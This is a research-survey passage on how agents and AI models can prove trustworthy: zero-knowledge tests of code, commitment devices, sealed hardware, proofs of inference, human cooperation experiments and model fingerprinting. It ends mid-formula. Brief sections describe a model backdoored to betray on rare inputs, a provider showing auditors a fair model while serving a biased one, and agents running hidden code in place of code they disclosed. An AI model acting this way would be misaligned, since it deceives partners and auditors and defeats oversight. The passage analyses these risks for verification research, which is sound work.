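Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a single meeting, but the code may also show an opponent how to exploit its owner. *Zero-Knowledge Cooperation*, a post by bryjnar on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the risk with threats. An agent that refuses to give in suffers when somebody carries out a threat, but it receives fewer threats once others know that it refuses. Few agents would refuse every threat, however. Someone who can save the planet by handing over £100 should do so. Making an exception for enormous threats does little harm, because they are hard to make and therefore rare. So a sensible agent has a threshold above which it gives in, but it does best if others believe that it has none.

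Suppose Ben can demand $200,000 from Anna, and that a threat costs him 10 cents for every dollar of damage he threatens. Anna gives in if the threatened damage is $1 million or more. If Ben learns this secret, he can spend $100,000 on a threat and make a profit of $100,000, even if they meet only once. If he knows only that her threshold is somewhere between zero and $10 million, with every figure equally likely, each extra dollar of threatened damage raises the amount he can expect to collect by 2 cents but costs him 10, so he leaves her alone.

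An agent's computing budget can be just as sensitive. If Ben knew how long Anna thinks before she acts, he could construct a situation slightly too complicated for her.

Secrecy has drawbacks for Anna, because it makes her look firmer than she is, and Ben may wonder what else she is hiding. A program like FairBot would defect against her if it couldn't read her code. She needs a way to prove that she will cooperate without revealing anything else, which cryptographers call a zero-knowledge proof.

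### A test on encrypted code

The post's main proposal uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. The result comes out encrypted under the same key. If Anna and Ben are software agents, the protocol works as follows:

1. Anna encrypts her code with a key that only she has and sends it to Ben.
2. Ben runs a test on the encrypted code. The test answers 1 if the code is trustworthy and 0 if it isn't, and signs the answer with Ben's secret key. All this happens under Anna's encryption, so Ben can't read the result.
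3. Ben sends the result to Anna, who decrypts it. She checks that it is a signed 1 or 0, and not a copy of her code, before sending the decrypted answer back.
4. Ben checks the signature. Anna could not have forged it, so he knows that the answer came from his test.

The signature must have only one valid form for each answer, or Ben could hide more of Anna's code in his choice of signature. Ben can't use the signed answer to convince anyone else, since he could have signed a 1 without running a test. The post describes the encryption as requiring too much computation to be practical and offers the protocol only as evidence that such a thing is possible.

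Anna never learns which test Ben ran. Instead of testing whether she is trustworthy, he could test whether she gives in to threats of $1 million, and learning that she does would be enough to make the threat described above profitable. Ten rounds of the protocol would locate any threshold up to $10 million to within $10,000. One commenter thought that Ben could do this without Anna's help, by learning what an encrypted 1 looks like and comparing it with the results of other tests. Bryjnar replied that good encryption includes a random element, so two encryptions of 1 look different, but conceded that Ben doesn't need to compare them as long as Anna will decrypt any single bit he chooses. Bryjnar could not think of a way for both agents to be sure which test had run.

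Anna can cheat too, by sending Ben honest code and running something else. The post treats this as a separate problem, but it matters more to Ben than any other part of the protocol. By Duclaux and colleagues' theorem on undetectable deviations, an agent that can swap its program unseen will defect in every equilibrium without randomisation, however thoroughly the other agent has tested the code it was shown.

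*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a way to rule out both kinds of cheating when someone sets the rules of an auction or a similar mechanism. The designer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which hides the rules but prevents her from changing them later. She then proves in zero knowledge that the hidden rules have stated properties, and afterwards that the outcome came from those rules. If Anna treated her code this way, Ben would learn only the properties she had agreed to prove, and he would know that her move came from the code she had committed to. But she would need an exact property to prove, such as "never charges a bidder more than he bid", and "trustworthy" is not exact enough.

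The post also suggests using past conduct as evidence without making it public. After each game, somebody publishes the results with a unique token in place of each player's name, and Anna can later prove to Ben alone that a token is hers. This protects her privacy, but she can leave out the games in which she defected unless Ben can tell whether her list is complete.

### A sealed room for copies

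In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagined an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. Ems can copy themselves, and most copies last only for a short task. Two ems can each put a copy into a "safe" that outputs only one bit of information. This lets one em show another that the second would agree with the first if it knew what the first knows. Hanson suggests that rulers could use safes to reassure wary citizens.

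A commenter on *Zero-Knowledge Cooperation* described a version for source code, in which copies of the two agents study each other's code inside a safe for several hours. Each copy reports "enter the contract", "do not enter" or "maybe", and the safe then deletes everything else. Anna's copy can find out what Ben's copy is looking for, which the encrypted test does not allow. But both agents must trust whoever runs the safe. Bryjnar objected that a safe which signs its reports on the agents' behalf must hold their secret keys and could use them to sign anything. The safe also does not stop Anna from sending in an honest copy and letting a different program make the actual move.

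### Handing one decision to a readable routine

Anna could avoid revealing most of her code by letting a short program make the one decision Ben cares about. Similarly, a human borrower could give a small program control of next month's wages and have it pay the lender on Friday, then pass the rest to the borrower. The lender then has to understand a few lines of code instead of the borrower, who keeps his plans and weaknesses private. The arrangement ends when the borrower has repaid the loan. Such a program can also set conditions, for example by following FairBot's rule.

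An agent that rewrote all of its code to suit one reader might lose abilities it needed, and the next reader might want something different. A temporary routine avoids both problems, as long as both sides can read the language it is written in.

The routine must be simple, so it will handle unexpected events badly. An exit clause would help, but a treacherous agent would hide its betrayal there, so the clause must be as readable as the rest. Readable code is also easier to attack, and the owners of some automated trading programs have lost money this way. The lender must also know that the program really does receive the wages, because if the borrower can redirect them by changing his bank details, she will lose her money even if the program works as promised.

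### Revealing a secret only on conditions

Sometimes an agent has to reveal a secret to reach a good agreement, but revealing it would also expose the agent to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, studied this problem using the example of two countries on the verge of war. In an illustration with invented figures, North and South dispute a territory worth 100, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. South wins a war 30 per cent of the time if its army is weak and 70 per cent if it is strong, and only South knows which. South's expected payoff from a war is therefore 20 if its army is weak and 60 if it is strong.

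North proposes how to split 100 with South. If it offers South 60, South accepts whether it is weak or strong, and North keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak South accepts and North keeps 80, but a strong South fights and North expects only 20. If South is equally likely to be weak or strong, the low offer is worth 50 to North on average, so North makes it, and a strong South goes to war. Both would have preferred a split of 70 to South and 30 to North over that war.

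South could invite inspectors to see its army. Economists have shown that when parties can prove their strength, they often all end up revealing it. The strongest reveal theirs, the next strongest do so to avoid looking weaker than they are, and eventually silence is a sign of weakness. But the inspectors would also find South's weak point, which is in one of two places. North gains 10 by striking the right place and loses 20 by striking the wrong one, so it won't strike without knowing which is which. A successful strike would cost South 30. Even with 70 of the territory, South would be left with 40, less than it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

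DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a commitment device that can examine the other player's device before acting. South's device reveals South's secrets only if North's device will offer the agreed split and not exploit the weak point. North's device offers the split only if South's device reveals the truth. If either player submits a different device, the other's device reveals nothing to that player and punishes them.

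They proved that these devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure for itself while the others punished it and kept their secrets from it. A punished player that knew those secrets could defend itself better. These outcomes include efficient ones, in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. In earlier models, players could make conditional commitments but could not prove what they knew, so an agreement also had to give nobody a reason to lie. That requirement sometimes rules out efficient outcomes. For example, a buyer and a seller who keep their valuations secret may fail to trade even when both would gain.

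The theorem's devices recognise only particular other devices, which makes them as brittle as the exact-copy program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapted Oesterheld's simulating program so that it runs the other programs to see whether they disclose and cooperate. Like the original, it cooperates without a full check with a small probability ε at each level of simulation, and no program learns which level it is in. Nobody can gain more by deviating than

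δ = u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where u is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1 per cent, the most that a player can gain is about 2 per cent of u.

Sharing a program may also let the other side read private information directly from the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for the strategy separate from the private information, so that a player can show only the strategy. Alternatively, copies of the agents could read each other's full code inside a secure box that deletes its contents if any copy tries to send out something another agent's device had refused to disclose. Unlike the safe in the LessWrong discussion, this box checks what a copy's message reveals as well as its length.

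They accept that no present institution or AI system is transparent enough for this, and that separately trained neural networks may be unable to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. North and South must still agree on a split, as they must with other readable programs.

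### What sealed hardware can prove

Engineers have built a partial version of the secure box, called a trusted execution environment. It is an area of a computer where the chip is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program inside. The chip can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement that identifies the code it has loaded by its hash. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. A user can therefore check the hash of a language model without seeing its weights.

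Schlegel and Sun (2025) write in *Conditional Recall* that protecting a model this way on Nvidia's Hopper chips slows it by no more than 7 per cent. They also list the hardware's known weaknesses, called side channels. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected programs by timing their use of fast memory, watching which memory addresses they use, and exploiting the way processors run instructions before determining whether they are needed.

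Sealed hardware can delete what it has processed, so it can help inventors, who often can't sell an idea without revealing it and can't charge for it afterwards. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) proposed that AI agents for the inventor and the investor negotiate inside such hardware, which deletes everything if they reach no deal. Suppose an idea is worth $1 million with investment, and the inventor could make $400,000 from it alone. Without protection, the investor would take the idea and pay nothing, so the inventor keeps it secret and earns $400,000. With the sealed hardware, the two split the extra $600,000 equally in the paper's model, so the inventor gets $700,000 and the investor $300,000.

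The protection fails if the secret is worth more than it would cost to break in. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among machines from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to recover it. If each breach has a probability p of detection and a provider who is caught pays a penalty C, the secret is safe up to a value of

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 10 per cent chance of detection and a penalty of $10 million, one machine can protect a secret worth about $1.1 million, and three can protect one worth about $11 million. The paper gives two inconsistent formulas for the chance of detection. The one used here assumes that the breaches are independent and that detecting any one of them exposes the whole group.

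Agents also have to respond sensibly to an attestation. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models play an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions, in 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer gave away, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything:

| What the inventor's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
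| It is not in a sealed environment | 0.303 |
| A text claims that it is | 0.445 |
| The text claims this, and an attestation confirms it | 0.468 |
| The text claims this, and the attestation fails | 0.091 |

On average, an unsupported claim had a much larger effect on disclosure than the proof that followed it, but the models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.237 to 0.640 when the attestation passed, while GPT-4o and two other models disclosed less than they had on the bare claim. All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed. The attestations were simulated, and Bottazzi and Park assume that a model which discloses more feels safer, though it might only be following the wording of its instructions. On these results, an honest agent that buys proper hardware can't count on a language model to disclose more to it in return.

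### Proofs that a particular model ran

Cryptographic proofs of inference (running a trained model on an input) don't require anyone to trust a chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights and, with each answer, a proof that those weights produced it. The user checks that the commitment matches the one for the announced model. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider proves each layer of the network separately and can prove them in parallel. For small models, each layer's proof is about 7 kilobytes.

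Such proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) that producing a proof typically multiplies the computing required by a thousand or more, and that the zkLLM system needs around 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) gives more detailed times for zkLLM at that size, and a time for a general-purpose compiler on a model with 7 billion parameters. The newest figures come from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system designed mainly to prove how a model was trained.

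| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment | *DiFR* |
| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 billion | 15.7 seconds for 512 tokens | *zkLLMPoT* |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens | *zkLLMPoT* |

A token is a word or part of a word. The systems prove somewhat different things, and the zkLLMPoT times count only the operations its proofs cover, so the table can't rank them exactly. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, and 23 days for the commitments. These figures look far too high, because a provider needs to commit to fixed weights only once, and a language model can process a finished answer in a single pass, as in the 512-token proofs. Still, two minutes is a long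 time to wait for proof of an answer that took seconds to write, and the leading models of 2026 are much larger than 13 billion parameters.

Anchuri and colleagues cut the time to milliseconds by checking only a sample of the computation. The provider commits to the value of every artificial neuron in the run. The user picks a random neuron in the output layer and recalculates its value from the neurons that feed into it. The user then picks one of those neurons and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. Picking neurons at random from the whole network would be less effective, because the differences between two models usually appear only in the later layers.

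In experiments, the method always detected a model that behaved very differently from the promised one, and two natural ways of forging the values failed. However, it reveals parts of the model, which zero-knowledge proofs are meant to keep secret. Its formal guarantee also covers only models whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised model's, so a copy with one small, treacherous change might pass.

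### The right model can still be untrustworthy

A provider could show auditors a fair model and then use a biased one for its customers. Attestation and proofs of inference can expose this substitution, which makes earlier tests more valuable. If an auditor has tested a set of weights for a year, a user can rely on the results only after confirming that the agent now runs on those same weights.

But a model trained to betray its partner on one input in a million would pass every identity check, because it is the model the provider committed to. The proof for an ordinary input shows only that the committed weights produced that answer. To prove that the model never betrays anyone, the provider would need a precise definition of betrayal and a proof that covers every possible input. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof for a particular model, and one may be practical for a short payment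 routine, but none of these proofs of inference is designed to show this for a language model.

The weights are also only part of an agent. The same model may act differently under different hidden instructions, which an attestation of the weights alone does not cover. A lender might receive a valid proof that a certain model wrote "I will repay on Friday" even though a different program controls the bank account.

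## Experiments on how people read and trust a partner

People cannot prove cryptographically how they will act, so a lender meeting a borrower for the first time has to judge the borrower by conversation, manner and face. To measure how accurate such judgements are, researchers let strangers talk, have them play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for money, and ask them to predict each other's choices.

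### Predictions after a conversation

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published the best-known of these experiments in 1993 as *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. Ninety-nine people met in groups of three and talked for 30 minutes, knowing that each of them would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0. Players could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative, and the others had a reason to try to detect the deception.

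In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan kept choices secret in a larger set of 267 such games. Each player received a single payment that combined the winnings from both games with a random amount, so nobody could work out what a partner had done. Players could make promises in one version but not in the other two. Across all versions, economics students defected 60.4 per cent of the time and other students 38.8 per cent.

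In the 1993 experiment, people predicted their partners' choices better than chance. In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined its results with those of replications by Brosig (2002) and by Reed and colleagues (2012), and of three new experiments of their own. Across the six experiments, 702 people made 1,368 predictions.

| Experiment | People | Predictions | Minutes of conversation | People in each conversation |
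|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 99 | 198 | 30 | 3 |
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 | 2 |
| Reed and colleagues | 158 | 158 | 10 | 2 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 | 3 or 4 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 | 3 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 | 2 or 3 |

Sparks and colleagues measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that someone predicts cooperation when the partner cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it when the partner defects. A ratio of 1 means the predictions carry no information. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

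The experiments' results differed by more than chance would explain. Study 1 found no ability, with a ratio of 0.90. Sparks and colleagues wondered whether small changes to the original method explained this, so they copied it more closely in study 2 and got a ratio of 2.19. Study 3 produced their highest ratio, 4.00, but its players knew that their choices would be revealed afterwards. Without study 3, the pooled ratio falls to 1.99. Study 1 had the largest conversation groups, which may have left each pair too little time together, though one failure among six is weak evidence for that.

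The pooled figure excludes people who announced that they would defect. In every known case their partners believed them and were right, so including them would have raised the apparent accuracy without showing that anyone can detect deception. Some players in the new studies already knew each other, but removing the known acquaintances from study 1 and from Brosig's data changed the results only slightly.

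### What the predictions are worth

A pooled odds ratio of 2.19 is easier to judge as a count of right and wrong guesses. Suppose 660 of 1,000 partners cooperate, and people correctly predict cooperation from 75 per cent (an invented figure) of these cooperators. To match that ratio, people must also wrongly predict cooperation from about 58 per cent of the defectors.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Share of predictions that are right |
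|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicts cooperation** | 495 | 197 | 72% |
| **Predicts defection** | 165 | 143 | 46% |

Partners whom people expect to cooperate do so 72 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for all partners. Those whom people expect to defect do so 46 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for all partners. Overall, 64 per cent of the predictions are right. That is better than the 56 per cent expected if the same predictions were assigned to partners at random, but slightly worse than the 66 per cent from predicting that everyone will cooperate.

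They are still useful to someone who can choose her partners. The political scientist John Orbell (1994) describes a game in which people may refuse to play. Refusing is worth zero, mutual cooperation is worth more than zero, and both mutual defection and being exploited are worth less than zero. Suppose a cooperator gains $1 from a cooperative partner and loses $2.20 to a defector. With a random partner from the table, she loses 9 cents on average, so she would do better to refuse. If she plays only with people she expects to cooperate, she gains 9 cents on average.

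Her favourable impression has a likelihood ratio of 75/58, or about 1.3. Each of the imaginary borrower's small repayments had a likelihood ratio of 1.19, so the lender learns a little more from half an hour of conversation than from one repaid small loan.

Knowing what a student studied would have helped an observer predict cooperation about as much as a conversation did. In the 267 games that Frank and colleagues ran, the odds of cooperating were 2.4 times as high for students of other subjects as for economics students, slightly more than the ratio for predictions made after a conversation. Economics students may differ from others in sex and age as well as in training, but an observer doesn't need to know which difference matters to make a forecast.

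Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran four one-shot games that differed only in what players earned from mutual cooperation. As that payoff rose, cooperation increased from 23 to 60 per cent, and people's expectations followed the actual rates closely. So people can judge fairly well from the payoffs how often strangers will cooperate, but they have much more trouble working out which strangers will.

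### When the game comes as a surprise

In the six experiments above, people knew about the game while they were talking. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) explained the game only after participants had talked. They put 105 students into groups of three same-sex strangers and let each group talk for ten minutes. Each student then had $3 to keep or to transfer to each of the others, and a transfer would double in value. Afterwards the students guessed what the others had done, earning a dollar for each correct guess.

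Students cooperated in 136 of 206 decisions, or 66 per cent. They correctly guessed how the others had treated them 109 times, while random guessing would be expected to get 108.1 right. Guessing "transfer" every time would have been right 136 times.

In 87 per cent of cases, students expected the other person to make the same choice they had made, whether that was to cooperate or to defect. They guessed after choosing, so some may have wanted to justify their choice. Others may have assumed that most people are like themselves. A guess made in either way is right only when both people happen to choose alike.

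Manson and colleagues also showed videos of the conversations to outsiders, who guessed the speakers' decisions in the game. Viewers who knew about the game beforehand did no better than chance. Viewers who did not know were right in 228 of 409 guesses, where chance would have given 210, a difference just short of statistical significance. The improvement came entirely from viewers who judged the opposite sex. The researchers had not predicted this and found it only by splitting the results afterwards, so it needs replication. Viewers who judged the same decision did not agree with each other, which suggests that they were not responding to any common signal, accurate or misleading.

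More than 90 per cent of the students treated both of their partners alike, so most seem to have had a settled tendency for a partner to detect, whether they arrived with it or formed it quickly. Students from richer neighbourhoods cooperated more. Students who scored higher on a test for mild psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a readiness to manipulate people, were less likely to cooperate with someone who had interrupted them often or with whom they had found nothing in common. Yet after taking account of the guessers' own choices, Manson and colleagues found that people expected more cooperation from those with higher scores, which is the impression a mimic needs to give.

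If deception were the main obstacle to prediction, people should have been easier to predict in the surprise games, because they had no reason to put on an act. They were harder to predict, and a plausible explanation is that people in the announced games were reading plans. Someone who knows that a game is coming can form an intention, discuss it and reveal it, while a student making small talk can give away only a general disposition. If that is right, the successful experiments show that people can sometimes foresee a choice a few minutes ahead, but they give less support to Frank's theory, which depends on lasting dispositions being visible.

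Other results complicate this explanation. DeSteno and colleagues (2012) also kept the game secret, and found that strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices more accurately than those who had chatted over the web. Kikuchi and colleagues (1997) kept the game secret during conversations on neutral topics, and found accurate predictions only among people who were generally trusting. The small-talk experiment also used shorter conversations than the 1993 one, and its players guessed after choosing. An experiment that varied only the announcement would be more informative than comparing these studies.

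### Detecting lies

Research on lie detection seems much more discouraging. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in which people judged whether somebody was lying. On average, the judges were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Research on predicting cooperation and research on detecting lies agree better when we put their results on the same scale. An odds ratio of 2.19 corresponds to about 60 per cent accuracy if a judge meets equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and recognises both equally well. The confidence interval runs from about 54 to 65 per cent. Its lower end matches the average accuracy of lie detection, so predicting a partner's behaviour may be somewhat easier than catching a liar, or hardly easier at all.

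If defectors are easier to detect than liars, promises may be part of the reason. Manson and colleagues argue that when players can make promises, detecting defectors becomes a matter of detecting liars, which would make the better results surprising. But a player does not have to lie. He can avoid the subject, promise half-heartedly or say that he has not decided, and his partner can ask again. In many lie-detection experiments, judges watch recordings of strangers and can't question them. Making a promise can also change what a player does, since some people who would otherwise have defected will not break their word.

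Talking also lets two players settle on a choice together. According to *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma are predictable because many people are conditional cooperators. Suppose Anna wants to cooperate if Ben will, and Ben feels the same. Once a friendly conversation makes each confident that the other will cooperate, both cooperate and both predict correctly. The conversation produced the behaviour they predicted, so neither had to read a fixed disposition in the other's face.

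### Faces, gestures and photographs

Soares listed microexpressions among the ways people leak information. Accurate predictions after a conversation do not show that people rely on these fleeting movements, because partners also hear each other's words and see each other's ordinary expressions. Reed and colleagues studied more visible expressions and found that people who smiled while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep the promise than people who showed contempt.

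Specific gestures have been less reliable cues. In the experiment by DeSteno and colleagues, people who often crossed their arms, leaned back and touched their hands or face gave less money to their partners. Manson and colleagues used the original coding instructions to count the same four gestures, but found that they predicted neither what people did nor what others expected of them.

Cameras may detect more than people can. *Eyes Wide Open* (2017), a press release from the Russian university Skoltech, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which eye movements could indicate whether a player was about to cooperate or betray. An ordinary partner has no such equipment, and a sign that only an instrument can detect does not help two people trust each other in person.

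Sylwester and colleagues (2012) showed people video clips of players in a similar game. Raters predicted the players' choices better than chance from clips of one to five seconds, but not from clips of one or two minutes. The longer clips may contain more distractions, or the short-clip result may be due to chance. Other studies of photographs and short videos found accurate judgements only under some conditions, or found none.

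Slepian and Ames (2016) found that judgements based on faces predicted how trustworthily people behaved, across 900 observations. They proposed that people learn from years of treatment what others expect of someone with their face, and intend to act accordingly. Someone with an honest face would therefore get used to being trusted and behave in a trustworthy way.

On this account, the face predicts behaviour much as the lesion predicted smoking. If a man with an untrustworthy-looking face resolved to become honest, his face would stay the same and strangers would still avoid him. Observers could benefit from judging by appearances, but people would have no extra reason to become trustworthy, and those who look untrustworthy would have less chance to show that they can be trusted.

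Observers sometimes believe that a trait predicts cooperation but do not use it to judge a particular person. Orbell found that people expected women as a group to cooperate more than men, but did not rely on this expectation when judging individuals.

### Whether readable cooperators come out ahead

Gauthier and Frank needed people to be readable enough for conditional cooperators to earn more than maximisers. The experiments allow a rough test of this. With payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0, and with random meetings, a conditional cooperator does better only if

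P(she trusts a cooperator) / P(she trusts a maximiser) > 1 + 1/r,

where r is the share of conditional cooperators. This is Gauthier's condition again, except that it also allows for pairs in which only one person trusts the other. The right-hand side is never less than 2. In the illustration based on the pooled experiments, the left-hand side is 75/58, or 1.3, so maximisers come out ahead however many cooperators there are.

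More suspicion would help only in theory. To trust fellow cooperators twice as often as maximisers without getting better at telling them apart, a cooperator would have to trust fewer than 8 per cent of maximisers and fewer than 16 per cent of cooperators. Sparks and colleagues found that people instead predict cooperation too often.

*Altruists with Green Beards* reaches the same conclusion from players' actual earnings. Its title refers to a thought experiment by the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which a gene gives its carriers both a green beard and a tendency to help others with green beards. Participants predicted choices better than chance, but selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators. Selfishness would therefore spread if higher earners had more children or imitators.

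Frank could reply that people outside the laboratory choose their partners, so a small advantage in judging them matters more. But partner choice also gives defectors a reason to be charming. Frank expected people to scrutinise partners more closely when cheats were common. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* adds that cheats should put more effort into manipulation when there is more to gain. The result could be a standoff, or an advantage for either the cheats or the people judging them.

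People may also trust for reasons other than expecting a partner to be honest. According to *Trust Versus Rationality*, trust may depend more on emotion than on calculation, and people may care more about what their action expresses than about what they gain from it. Someone who trusts a stranger because distrust would feel rude has not necessarily judged the stranger to be honest. How often people trust is therefore a poor measure of how well they can tell whether a partner is honest.

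### Feeling more visible than one is

People overestimate how well others can read them. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998) called this *The Illusion of Transparency*. In one experiment, people lied to an audience and then estimated how many listeners had caught them. In another, people tried to keep a straight face while drinking something unpleasant, and estimated how many observers could tell. Both groups' estimates were too high. Gilovich and colleagues suggested that people start from their own vivid experience and don't adjust enough for the fact that others don't share it.

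Capraro and Halpern used this misjudgement to explain why anonymous strangers cooperate. In the earlier example, where the benefit was three times the cost and partners cooperated 60 per cent of the time, a player had to put the chance of detection above 56 per cent for cooperation to be rational.

The real chance of detection seems to be much lower. In the illustration above, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting lowers the chance that his partner expects cooperation from 75 per cent to 58 per cent. If the partner acts on that expectation, this is like a detection rate of 23 per cent. Cooperation would then be worthwhile only if the benefit were more than about seven times the cost. The true rate may be lower still, because this estimate assumes that the signs would change with the player's plan, rather than come from a fixed trait such as his face.

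An honest person can have the same illusion. If Anna feels sincere and assumes that Ben can see it, she may not bother to give him better evidence, such as a reference or a deposit. Ben sees only a pleasant stranger, so he is right to hesitate, but Anna may take his hesitation as an insult.

### Helping without asking the price

Observers can also learn from how somebody reaches a decision. In *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) let people decide whether to help someone at a cost to themselves. They could first look up the exact cost. Observers then decided how far to trust them with money. People who helped without looking up the cost gained more trust, and they also proved more trustworthy with the observers' money. A second experiment found similar results when the signal was how long people spent considering the cost.

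Helping without first checking the cost can be an informative signal. Suppose helping costs $1 nine times out of ten and $11 otherwise. A calculating person who helps only when it costs $1 pays 90 cents on average. If he pretends to be generous and helps without looking, he pays $2 on average, so the pretence costs him $1.10. Someone who would help at either price loses nothing by not looking. Not checking therefore costs the mimic more than it costs the person he is imitating, as Frank required of a reliable signal.

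People can send this signal deliberately as well as unintentionally. They were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. The signal was still informative in these experiments, but the amounts of money were small. A swindler who expects to gain thousands from an observer's trust can easily afford to spend $1.10 on sending the signal.

The same reasoning applies to the candidate, the hitchhiker and anyone else who stops to calculate whether keeping a promise is in their interest. Even if they decide to keep it, observers learn that they might have decided otherwise. Observers learn less about someone who never makes the calculation.

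### When the partner is a machine

People look for signs of character even in a software partner, which doesn't blush or laugh nervously. DeSteno and colleagues had a humanoid robot perform the four supposedly untrustworthy gestures, and people expected it to give them less money than when it made other movements. The robot's operators could have paired any gesture with any policy, so the gestures were evidence only of which gestures the operators had chosen.

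People's beliefs about what kind of partner they have can matter more than how the partner behaves. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with either a person or a bot, and sometimes misled them about which it was. Bots that people took for humans were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate. The advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a bot.

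More transparency made more cooperation possible among programs that read each other's code, but those programs had different information from the people in this experiment. FairBot can determine from its opponent's code whether the opponent will cooperate. The label "bot" did not describe the program's policy, and it led people to cooperate less with a partner that would have rewarded them for cooperating.

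*Algorithm Exploitation*, by Karpus and colleagues (2021), points to exploitation rather than distrust as the reason people cooperate less with machines. Participants played one-shot games with a human or an AI partner. They expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human, but they cooperated with it less and more often took advantage of the cooperation they expected. They treated the AI roughly as PrudentBot treats an unconditional cooperator, by defecting against it, though they did not treat a generous human this way. Better evidence that a machine will cooperate could therefore lead people to exploit it more, unless there is also evidence that its cooperation depends on theirs.

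In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against robots and still departed from the best strategy, even though playing against robots rules out several of the usual explanations for doing so. Some of the cooperation and defection in experiments with human partners may therefore be ordinary error, which a partner could not read as a sign of character.

The 2019 and 2021 experiments came before the wide use of chatbots. A chatbot can discuss the game beforehand and make promises about it, which seems to be what helped people most in the human experiments. But guilt or habit may help a person keep a promise, and listeners have spent their lives among people with similar feelings. That experience gives them much less reason to think that a program's fluent promise has any connection with the part of the program that will make the choice.

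## Experiments on what the outputs of AI models reveal

People can infer little from a chatbot's manner about the choices it will make, but researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times and compare the answers statistically. They can usually identify the model, even with only black-box access. Its size is harder to recover, the preferences it picked up in training are harder still, and any goal its makers have hidden in it is the hardest.

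### Which model is answering

Customers usually reach a language model through an API, which accepts text and returns the model's reply. They see the model's name but not its weights, so a provider could sell them a cheaper model under the name of a more expensive one. Asking the model what it is isn't a reliable check. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that one of Microsoft's small Phi-3 models gave replies identifying it as GPT-4.

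One method sends a model eight prepared questions and passes the replies to a small neural network, which picks the most likely source from 42 model versions. The tests used models running under system prompts (hidden instructions that an operator places before the user's message) that were not in the network's training data. The network was right 95.3 per cent of the time with eight questions and about 90 per cent with three. When it had not been trained on a model and had only a stored sample of that model's replies, accuracy fell to 81.2 per cent.

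Ordinary replies also identify their source. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that distinguished texts by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with 97.1 per cent accuracy. The differences persisted after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts. Style accounts for much of the difference. According to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), accuracy on the same task was still 88.9 per cent with the words in random order, and 73.1 per cent from formatting alone. These stylistic traits are side channels in the same sense as posture and cadence. They are less reliable on unfamiliar material. The method in *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) reached 74.27 per cent when both the kind of text and the model version were new to it.

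One-word answers are enough if there are several of them. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models to "name a smell", "name a villain" and so on. Most models give the same popular answers, but each has a few unusual favourites that it repeats. When most models say "lavender", for example, one says "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. Parikh recorded how often each model gave each answer and estimated the probability that it would do so again as

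(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V),

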